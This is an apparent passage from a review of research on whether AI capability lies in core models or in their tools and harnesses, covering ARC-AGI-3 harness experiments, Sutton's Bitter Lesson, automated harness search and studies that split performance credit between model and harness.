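A calculator is the easiest case for both accounts, since it adds a service to Drexler's network and a skill in Chollet's sense. It makes a model's answer to a mortgage problem more reliable, but only if the model can set up the calculation.

A chess engine shows the difference between skill and generality more clearly. Suppose a model that plays chess badly sends every position to an engine and repeats its answer. The combined system plays superbly. Now suppose the rules change so that each player may move two pawns in one turn. An ordinary engine can't play this game, but a person who knows chess can start playing within a minute and improve from there. The model has to rely on its own poor play unless it writes a new engine or somebody supplies one.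 Drexler's account allows for the system to gain a new engine, but its generality then depends on how quickly and reliably it can produce one.

The model also has to recognise when it should not override the engine. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance. Around the turn of the century, human players still improved results by choosing among the moves their programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Once the tool is good enough, a weak player's judgement can make results worse, so a weak model might do best by relaying every answer unchanged. It would still need other judgement to detect that the rules of the game had changed.

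Almost any system can look general if it can consult human experts through a tool. An assistant that sends a photograph of a rash to a dermatologist and a question about a lease to a solicitor really does cover a wide range of questions for the customer. On Chollet's account, the general ability lies with the experts, because each unfamiliar question takes more of their time and the assistant gets no better at answering the next one. A plug-in is similar, except that the engineer who writes it does the thinking before the customer asks.

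### Programs that a model writes during a task

Tools that a model writes for itself are the hardest case because they are still tools, but no outside person needs to understand the task first. Researchers have tested them on ARC-AGI-3.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that records every action and the resulting board in a log file. The model can read the file, search it for text, or analyse it with Python programs it writes. Each game begins with an empty workspace, so nothing carries over from earlier games.

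In one maze game, where every command moves two blocks at once, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move, though it had not been told to write a simulator. It then searched the possible joint positions of the blocks for routes of more than 50 actions. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on this game in all five runs, but averaged 34.2% without the log. In another game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 replayed its recorded actions through a simulator it had written, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and revised a rule it had inferred wrongly.

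GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, went further in the same harness. According to ARC Prize, it wrote board readers, search programs and planners for each game, and sometimes small libraries. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a navigation program, added one for combat, and later wrote one that modelled the patrols. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened. Astra divided the game into parts as it discovered them, and built a tool for each when it needed one.

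These programs are narrow, but the models wrote them to learn the games and weren't given them in advance, so they count in favour of general ability on both Chollet's account and Drexler's. The results also qualify the claim that a plug-in leaves generality unchanged. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% across the 25 public games without the log and 41.2% with it. The log contains no knowledge of any particular game, yet it helped the combined system learn many of them in fewer actions. Chollet's point applies best to plug-ins built for one kind of task.

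Much of the gain came from being able to program. With the log available, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for text, and 38.3% once it had Python. Keeping the programs mattered much less. When the researchers deleted all the model's own files after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, because GPT-5.5 could use the abilities in its weights to reconstruct what it needed from the full log.

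The games suit this method because their rules never change and a program can check its predictions exactly. A tenant dispute or a disappointing clinical trial does not allow such a check. ARC Prize also notes that its human participants had no interpreter or scratch pad, so the results reflect the model and its tools together. It describes Astra's programs but gives no score for them, and Astra may not have needed them, since it scored 62.7% and 99.9% on a separate set of games in two simpler harnesses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

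### Tools that a model keeps for later tasks

A general system should also get better at new tasks as its collection of tools grows. Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether a model could build one reusable harness for ARC-AGI-3 and improve it from experience. The model wrote the harness, which is the software that calls it during play, including the code for memory, planning and reading the board. It then used records of how the harness had performed on five development games to revise the whole program twice. Nobody edited the code or gave advice. After each stage, the researchers tested the harness on 20 held-out games whose results the model never saw.

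They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 independent series of harnesses. From the initial version to the second revision, scores rose by an average of 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain is −1.44 to 7.35 points, so the average benefit may be zero. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its costs by more than three quarters, but its held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

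Some failures occurred because the models deployed revisions they should have rejected. They could have kept the previous version, but never did so in 54 revisions. When the researchers instead chose whichever version had scored best on the development games, the average held-out gain rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

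The study does show that models can build good tools for games they have not seen. Astra's final harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the held-out games. Improving a harness was less reliable than building one, at least over two revisions with five games of feedback. Scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points across ten runs of one unchanged harness. All 25 games were public, so the models may have encountered some of them in training.

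Lenton and colleagues studied longer experience with many small tasks. Their benchmark uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. A system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule returns several times with a fresh grid. Each puzzle has a budget of 16 points. Each wrong answer or worked demonstration uses one point, and failure uses all 16. A system that solves a puzzle after two wrong answers and three demonstrations therefore uses 5/16 of its budget, or about 31%.

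After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze each system and gave it fresh puzzles with familiar rules, then 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They compared its spending *U* with the spending *U*₀ of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

The program library in the table stores a Python program for each rule and runs it when the rule comes up again. GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B. The "guided harness" is a general-purpose harness with added instructions to write, check, save and reuse such programs.

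| What the system kept | Model | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program library | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% (−2% to 9%) |
| Program library | GLM-5.3 Flash | 81% | 5% (−6% to 14%) |
| Programs and notes in a guided harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% (−2% to 16%) |
| Changes to the weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% (23% to 35%) |

Stored programs saved a great deal when a rule came up again, but nothing measurable on unseen rules. Chollet's distinction would predict this, since a program that mirrors a grid doesn't help with a puzzle about counting shapes. PRO-LONG's results on NetHack, a dungeon game, fit the same pattern. Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.6 keep its log over five attempts, and its best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. But all five attempts started from the same seed, so the model was returning to a dungeon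 it had already explored.

Training the weights helped Qwen with unseen rules, although the comparison isn't entirely even. Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had expert guidance that Qwen never saw. Part of what Qwen learned was how to operate the harness, where it had done so badly before. But it also solved more unseen puzzles than it had in the plain loop, so it probably learned something about the puzzles too.

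Stored programs may not always fail. The rules in both sets of puzzles draw on the same 160 basic operations, so a system could in principle have extracted common parts from its old programs and used them to write new ones faster. None of the tested systems gained measurably in this way, but most used fairly small models on the easiest version of the benchmark, and stronger models might succeed.

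## The case for building capability into the core model

In Lenton and colleagues' puzzles, changing Qwen's weights helped it with rules it had never seen, but stored programs did not. The best-known argument for expecting the same elsewhere comes from a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation work best by a large margin. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that these methods are search and learning. Sutton's reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of it can improve a program only by building in human knowledge, such as a grandmaster's rules for judging a chess position. But within a few years much more computation becomes available, and a simpler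 program that can use it outperforms theirs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions.

Sutton wrote before language models commonly used tools. Applied to them, the argument runs as follows:

1. General methods that use more computation outlast structure that people design by hand.
2. Harnesses and special tools are structure that people design by hand.
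3. Therefore developers should put their effort into the core model.

The case for building capability into the core model depends heavily on whether hand-made structure keeps its value as models improve. Suppose a planning program makes a model as good as one trained with eight times the computation. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a model without the planner will match today's combined system in six years for the same money, since 2³ = 8. But the developer could attach the planner to the new model too, and if it still gives an eightfold gain, there is no reason to drop it. Dropping it makes sense only if better models gain less from the planner or if it starts to hinder them.

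More computation can also be an inefficient way to improve a model. Guo and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million hours of processor time to train, 4.4 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored only 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.7 points higher on a set of school mathematics problems. Gains on such tests shrink as scores approach the top, so these figures probably understate the difference between the models. Developers can also use computation for reinforcement learning instead of size, which is learning in Sutton's sense.

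### Steering the model and reaching the world

The premise that harnesses and tools are hand-designed structure covers two different kinds of software. The harness for an assistant that does a charity's bookkeeping might contain a fixed procedure: list the month's invoices, match each one to a payment, recheck any that don't match, and stop when the totals agree. The assistant also has a connection to the bank. A better model could work out the procedure without the harness, but it would still need the connection to find out which payments left the account this morning, because training can't provide that information.

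Sutton's argument therefore applies to software that steers the model's reasoning, but it gives no reason to use training to replace tools that reach private or recent data or act in the world. Likewise, training can take over much of the harness's control loop, which decides what happens next, and some of the work of choosing what to keep in the context, but the model still needs somewhere to save its files and a program to carry out its requests.

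Only some checking can move into the model. A developer can train the bookkeeping assistant to add up the totals again before it reports them. But a rule that the treasurer must approve every payment over £1,000 exists because the assistant might be wrong, so letting the assistant decide would defeat the rule's purpose. Guo and colleagues expect a similar division, with more short sequences of behaviour moving into the weights while the harness continues to supply access, storage and safety controls.

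A code interpreter doesn't fit neatly on either side. It holds no private data and need not change anything outside its sandbox, but a model can use it to test 10,000 cases in a moment. It uses computation efficiently, and nobody has to build knowledge of a particular problem into it, so Sutton's argument is, if anything, a reason to keep it.

### How a model absorbs work from its harness

Building a capability into the model usually begins with a prompt. The developer of a coding assistant might tell the model that it can run a project's tests and ask it to do so before finishing. If the model often skips this step, the developer can write a harness that enforces the order: find the fault, edit the code, run the tests, and try again if they fail. The harness also produces records of successful runs, which the developer can use to train the model. The next stage is reinforcement learning,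 in which the model has access to the tools and is rewarded for attempts that pass the tests. Eventually the model may plan the work without instructions, and the developer can delete the part of the harness that enforces the order.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes this kind of training for a programming model. Each task combines a description of a fault or missing feature, a working copy of a real software project, and tests that check the solution. The team built over 100,000 such environments in 12 programming languages.

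Some tasks were too hard for the model at first, so the team added hints about what to inspect or verify, without giving away the solution. The model then solved roughly 20% of the tasks it had always failed. The team produced a new record of each solution, in which the model appeared to reach the same fix from the original description alone, and trained the model on these records. The hints had been in the context, like any instruction from a harness, and the training was meant to teach the model to look in the right places without them.

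During reinforcement learning, the model earned the main reward only if it fixed the fault without breaking anything that already worked. It lost points for badly formed tool calls and gained some for finding the right files, even if the attempt failed. A second model judged its working methods, including whether it reproduced the fault before fixing it and tested the fix afterwards, steps that a harness could also enforce from outside.

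After such training, it is hard to say whether the skill belongs to the core model or to the extension. The program that runs the tests stays outside the model, but the ability to decide when to run it and to interpret a failure is in the weights. Without the test runner, the model can't use part of what it learned. A model without this training may not use the same test runner well, as when DeepSeek-R1 often did not use its code interpreter. The combined system's score therefore can't be neatly divided between the model and the extension.

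A model trained with tools also learns from the tools' errors. In an early sample, the KwaiKAT team found that about 16% of attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. Some of these failures led to a wrong reward, so training could penalize the model for a good fix. Repairs to the sandbox brought the error rate below 2%.

### Do better models depend less on the harness?

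If models take over the work of their harnesses, the choice of harness should matter less over time. Results that Guo and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from twelve Python projects, seem at first to show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the problems, depending on the harness, a spread of 20 points. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

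Most of this narrowing comes from one result, the 33.6% from a run labelled June 2024. The other Claude 3.5 Sonnet results use the October 2024 version where the version is specified. Without the June run, the early range is 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points. The later range also mixes two models, with the 73.2% coming from Opus 4 and the higher scores from Opus 4.5.

Comparing the same two harnesses across several models is more informative. SWE-agent with tools gives the model commands for editing files and a loop for repairing code. Mini-SWE-agent reduces that design to about 100 lines of Python and leaves most of the planning to the model. If models are taking over the planning, Mini-SWE-agent should catch up with SWE-agent.

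| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap in points | Gap as a share of what mini-SWE-agent left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gap shrinks from 10.4 points to 5.6, but higher scores also leave fewer problems for the fuller harness to solve. To account for this, the last column shows the gap as a share of the problems that mini-SWE-agent failed to solve (10.4 / 47.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). By this measure, the advantage falls only from 22% to 17%. The runs come from public reports with different settings, so a change this small is weak evidence of absorption.

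The benchmark also has flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. A system that wrote correct code could therefore still fail about 16% of the whole set, so the highest scores are closer to the practical limit than they look. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers a solution needs little help from any harness, which would narrow the spread even if planning had not improved.

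On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, a model's score still varies widely between harnesses. Guo and colleagues compared results for 20 models, each tested in at least three harnesses, and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst harness.

### Models that learn one harness too well

A model trained with a harness can learn that harness's conventions along with the task. The KwaiKAT team describes three ways this happens. The model can get used to one format for tool calls and make more errors when the format changes. It can come to depend on the order in which the harness presents earlier steps. It can also rely on the harness's signals for when to reflect or stop, and plan badly without them.

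This weakens the case for building capability into the core model, because an ability that works in only one harness is less general than it looks. To address this, the team varied the harness during training. It changed tool names, input and output formats, and prompt wording, but kept the tools' functions the same. It also trained the model in several real harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. Some of these shorten or rearrange the context, so the model had to learn to work with incomplete information.

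The remedy makes sense, but the published scores provide little evidence of how well it worked, because the team ran its main comparison of models in Claude Code, one of the harnesses it had used for training. Testing the remedy would require a harness the model had not been trained in, and a second model trained in only one harness for comparison.

A model doesn't always do best in its own developer's harness, either. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 in ten harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code came last at 58.0%, and several outside harnesses scored above 70%. Familiarity with a harness may help a model, but better harness design can evidently help more.

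### Harnesses found by automated search

Sutton objects to structure that people design by hand. If a computer finds a good harness by trying many, it has used search, which is one of the methods he recommends. His argument holds whether search produces a program or a set of weights. Lee and colleagues cite his essay in support of their work, in which a coding model writes and improves harnesses while the weights of the model inside them stay fixed.

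Their system, also called Meta-Harness, keeps the code, score and full activity log of every harness it has tried. In each round, Claude Code reads these files, looks for the causes of failures and writes a new version. In the Terminal-Bench search, the first six revisions all lowered the score. After two failures, Claude Code found that both versions contained the same change to the prompt, which had led the model under test to delete files it still needed. The seventh revision only added a short summary of the computer's installed languages, software and files before the model's first run, leaving the rest of the harness unchanged.

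With this summary added, Opus 4.6 passed 76.4% of trials, compared with 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness from which the search started. The summary saves the two to four turns that a model usually spends looking around. A model could gather the same information with a few commands, so training might later make this summary unnecessary too.

The gain is small, and the researchers used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the harness for code written for particular tasks, but a search can fit a set of tasks in less visible ways. Their other experiments tested harnesses on new material. A harness for sorting texts into categories averaged 73.1% on nine datasets, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. Another harness, which looks up solved examples, raised scores on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across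 five models, but it was only 1.3 points better than an ordinary keyword search for examples.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* that studies of this kind leave out an obvious comparison. A search gives the model many attempts at the same tasks, so researchers should check whether repeated attempts with an unchanged harness would do just as well. The team tested a related method, Agentic Harness Engineering, on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench, but did not rerun Meta-Harness itself.

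Across three models, the original harness averaged 68.2%. When each model tried every task five times and picked its own best attempt, the average rose to 72.3%. Five rounds of revising the harness, also without access to the tests, gave 67.4%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the revised harness, because a developer can reuse a good harness on later tasks, whereas the other method needs five attempts at every task. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested reuse by revising the harness on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose the best version, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. With so few tasks, they could have missed a small improvement, but there was no sign of a large one.

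The same study found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, tools and procedures while it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both models were limited to 2,000 actions in both conditions. Memory accounted for only part of the gain. The models also wrote tools, including one that compares successive frames of a game. But they were adapting each harness to one game at a time. Lehmann and Vahdati got more modest results on games not used for the revisions, which suggests that a reusable harness is harder to find.

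Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less to gain because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. That would fit the idea that models have already learned to do much of the work in training, but it is hard to reconcile with the wide spreads that Guo and colleagues found in public results.

Automated search still depends on a capable core model. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, after coding models had improved greatly. Work on the core can therefore improve the harness too, so a developer does not have to choose between them.

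### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a few billion parameters that gives up most of its encyclopaedic knowledge but reasons well and uses tools. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Gawronsky, in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, quotes Karpathy's prediction of "cognitive cores that are very good at even like a billion parameters". Karpathy was describing a model that people might have in 20 years.

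The idea accepts Sutton's argument for reasoning but not for storing facts. Houliston and colleagues' experiments with database lookup give it some support.

It may not be possible to separate reasoning cleanly from knowledge, because a model needs some knowledge to realise which facts to look up. Suppose a patient asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee and mentions that she also takes warfarin. A model that knows warfarin thins the blood will check whether the two are safe together. A model without that knowledge might look up only the usual dose of ibuprofen, even though it could also look up whether the drugs interact.

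Training raises a similar difficulty. Karpathy has pointed out that examples of thinking in training data are hard to separate from factual knowledge. He expects models to grow before they can shrink, because developers will need large models to rewrite that data in a form that teaches small models to think.

Gawronsky argues that the prediction has come true early, but the 2026 results that come closest to testing it suggest otherwise. Guo and colleagues report scores for several sizes of Qwen3.5, all using the same harness, on WebArena, where models carry out tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. The 27-billion-parameter version completed 41.5% of the tasks, and scores fell steadily through the 9-, 4- and 2-billion-parameter versions. The websites supply much of the information that these tasks require, so the smaller models probably lacked more than factual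 knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini with the same single tool, a command line. GPT-5.4 solved 75.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 59.4%. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the result can't show how many parameters a good core would need. But it fits Goedecke's observation in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that larger models tend to solve problems better and stay coherent for longer when they use tools.

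Some older small models have done surprisingly well with the right support. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, completed 2.4% of WebArena tasks without a harness and 24.1% in a system called AgentSymbiotic, slightly more than the much larger GPT-4 did in a standard browser harness. But Guo and colleagues warn that such systems can differ in their training data as well as their harnesses. A small model that has learned to operate a particular group of websites is useful, but Karpathy's core would have to handle websites and problems that nobody had prepared it for.

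These are all general-purpose small models, so they don't test his proposal directly. To do that, a developer would have to train a small model to reason while leaving out most facts, give it a search engine, and compare it with a large model on unfamiliar problems.

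## How much performance comes from the model and how much from its harness

Testing a core model requires some harness, so the model's score also depends on what the harness lets it see and do. ARC Prize measured how large this effect can be by running one model on the same ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

Both harnesses show the model each frame of the game as text and pass its chosen action to the game. They differ in what the model can see on later turns. The Standard harness keeps earlier frames and the model's visible replies, and it prompts the model to include any notes for later turns in those replies. It discards the model's private reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. Once the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest turns.

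The Provider Adapter harness uses each model developer's own context features. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and replaces old turns with a summary, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The games came from ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private set.

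| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
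| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Raising the effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. No single number can therefore describe how much the harness adds, which is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort.

Extra reasoning probably helps with every action in the Standard harness because Astra has to work out the game afresh each time. In the Provider Adapter, most of that work is still in the context. Scores there are also close to 100%, so extra reasoning can't raise them much, though it might matter again on harder games.

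Much of the Provider Adapter's gain probably comes from the summaries, because it still adds 61.5 points with effort set to none, when Astra should have little private reasoning to keep. The dip at low effort in the Standard harness may have a related cause. At low effort, Astra may do some of its reasoning in private and lose it after each action, whereas with effort set to none it would do all its thinking in visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not explain the dip, which may be due to chance.

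The Provider Adapter cost less at every level of effort, so its higher scores did not come from spending more on computation. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### Whether a test should discard a model's reasoning

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company read Sol's attempts to find out why it scored so low. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them. In long games, it could no longer see its early moves either.

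OpenAI then turned on retained reasoning, followed by compaction. With both on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported a score only for the two together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI argues for these settings on the grounds that it trains its models to use them and turns them on in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them measures a condition that most of its customers never encounter. ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that comparing models from different developers requires a common interface. It also argues that the harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games while leaving the model to choose what to write down, and that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

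OpenAI's argument is stronger for a customer who wants to know how well a product will work, and ARC Prize's is stronger for someone comparing core models. But a common interface can still favour some models over others. A model trained to keep its thinking private loses more performance in the Standard harness than one that thinks in its visible replies. However, choosing what to write down is a useful ability, and Astra has it. One of its notes began "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recording the turn, its position, what it was carrying and its direction. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

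TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes what happens when people confuse the model's contribution with the harness's. News coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so changing the model alone still added 54.9 points.

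The shares of the 92.1-point difference credited to the model and the harness depend on which is changed first, unless both models gain equally from the harness. Changing the model first credits it with 54.9 points and leaves 37.2 for the harness. If the harness were changed first, its share would be Sol's gain from the Provider Adapter, and the model would get the rest.

### Facts that a model can't look up again

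*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when a model can cope with losing old turns. In short artificial tasks, the model learned a fact, worked through routine steps, and then had to choose the fact from ten options. The tasks came in two versions, and the model could look the fact up again in only one of them. One harness kept the full history, and another kept only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact when the model had to choose.

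With the full history, gpt-6-luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, got all 200 tasks right in both versions. With the shortened history, it still got all 200 right when it could look the fact up, but only 15 when it couldn't. Guessing would get about 20 right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, showed the same pattern, with all 200 right when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't, because it didn't guess.

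The low scores are unsurprising, since a model is bound to fail when the only record of a fact is gone. Both models recovered completely when they could look the fact up, though gpt-6-luna used 31% more tokens on the final question and its lookups. Dropping old turns reduced the total number of tokens but made whole tasks three to four times as expensive. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and removing the start of the history loses that discount.

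Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes, in the same words as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, raised its success on the unrecoverable facts only to 28.5%. Its notes contained the needed fact in only 21.5% of tasks, though it used the fact every time they did. It wrote the notes before it was clear which details would matter.

In ARC-AGI-3, many of the important facts are rules that the model has inferred and can't look up in the game. Lencevicius therefore tried to break down the gap between the two harnesses by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games with four versions of the harness, changing one main feature at each step.

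| Version | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summary with notes | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summary without notes | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The total gap is 62.6 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them adds 53.8 points, or 86% of the gap. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowers the score by 26.8 points, and keeping the private reasoning raises it by 35.5, or 57% of the gap. The two gains add up to more than 100% because the step between them is a loss. The results suggest that notes and retained reasoning serve partly the same purpose, since a model with good summaries and notes came within 9 points of the full Provider Adapter.

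These percentages are very uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run of each harness version per game. In one game, two runs of the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. In the same game, the third version scored 71.4 in one run and 18.1 in a replacement run with a larger summary budget. The table counts the replacement, and using the earlier run instead would reduce the share for private reasoning from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games in which the published gap was at least 20 points, so the average effect across all games is probably smaller.

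### Studies that divide the credit

Other researchers have compared several models in several harnesses to see which matters more, and their answers differ widely, even for programming. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a set of programming tasks and used it to compare three established harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model in long tasks if the models are about equally capable. They ran their own experiment and collected results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of models in different harnesses.

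Two studies covered tasks other than programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested medical work such as calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient records and handling insurance denials on hospital websites.

| Source | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Result |
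|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 3 open-weight models in 3 established harnesses | 642 programming tasks | Model explains 2.7% of the variance in outcomes, harness 0.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 closely matched models in 3 deliberately unequal harnesses | 100 programming tasks | Scores vary 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reported by Zhang and colleagues | Several models in a coding harness and a general one | 50 programming tasks | Gaps of 34, 34 and nearly 48 points for single models |
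| Starace | 5 models in 3 harnesses | 139 research questions | Gap of up to 28 points for a single model |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight models in 5 harnesses | 107 medical tasks | Model explains 58% of the variance in average scores, harness 12%, interaction 12%, chance between runs 18% |

### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement is about what the researchers measured. A model's average score in one harness can be written as

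y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

where μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the effect of the harness, γ is their interaction and ε is chance variation between runs. The shares for the medical tasks describe how much each term contributes to differences between average scores. Dan and colleagues instead analysed every single success or failure. Most of the variation at that level comes from some tasks being harder than others (31.7%) and from chance (65.0%), which leaves little for either the model or the harness.

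Leaving out these sources and rescaling the shares of the model, the harness and their interaction to 100% makes the results easier to compare. For Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same shares can be calculated from the nine average scores they published.

| Source | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71% | 15% | 15% |
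| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |

On this scale, the model matters several times as much as the harness in both the medical study and the programming study with the tiny percentages. The result from Zhang and colleagues is still very different because of how they designed their experiment.

The study used GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so differences between models were bound to be small. The harnesses ranged from a minimal one, without retries or checks, to one that reviewed each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Replacing GLM-5.1 with a model that scored 30 points lower in every harness would have raised the share of the performance differences attributed to the model from 3% to 92%, even though the harnesses would have helped exactly as much.

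The medical study has a real example of this effect. When Wang and colleagues included all five models, scores on questions about long patient records varied 0.64 times as much between harnesses as between models. With only their three main models, scores varied 1.45 times as much between harnesses as between models. Whether the harness matters more than the model therefore depends on which models and harnesses are compared.

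The quality of the harnesses matters for the same reason. The three in the large programming study are all established products, and the two stronger models scored between 95.6% and 97.7% on the repaired tasks across all three, with GLM-5.3 scoring lowest in the simplest harness. Scores this close to 100% can't differ much. The weakest model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, which was harder and had more faulty tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models in the standardised harness were within 4.9 points of each other.

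How much the harness matters also depends on the task. A programmer's files stay on the disk, so a model that has lost track of a function can open the file again, as in the version of Lencevicius's test where the model could look up the fact. Patient records are also files, but they are too long for the model to read at once, and it can lose its progress through them. On questions about patient records, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance, compared with about a quarter across all the medical tasks.

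Many of the differences between harnesses on medical tasks came from whether the model delivered an answer at all. Wang and colleagues found that, on two types of task that require an answer, the share a given model answered varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. The ZeroClaw harness, running the model Qwen3.6, ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. A low score caused by timeouts is weak evidence about whether the model could have done the calculations.

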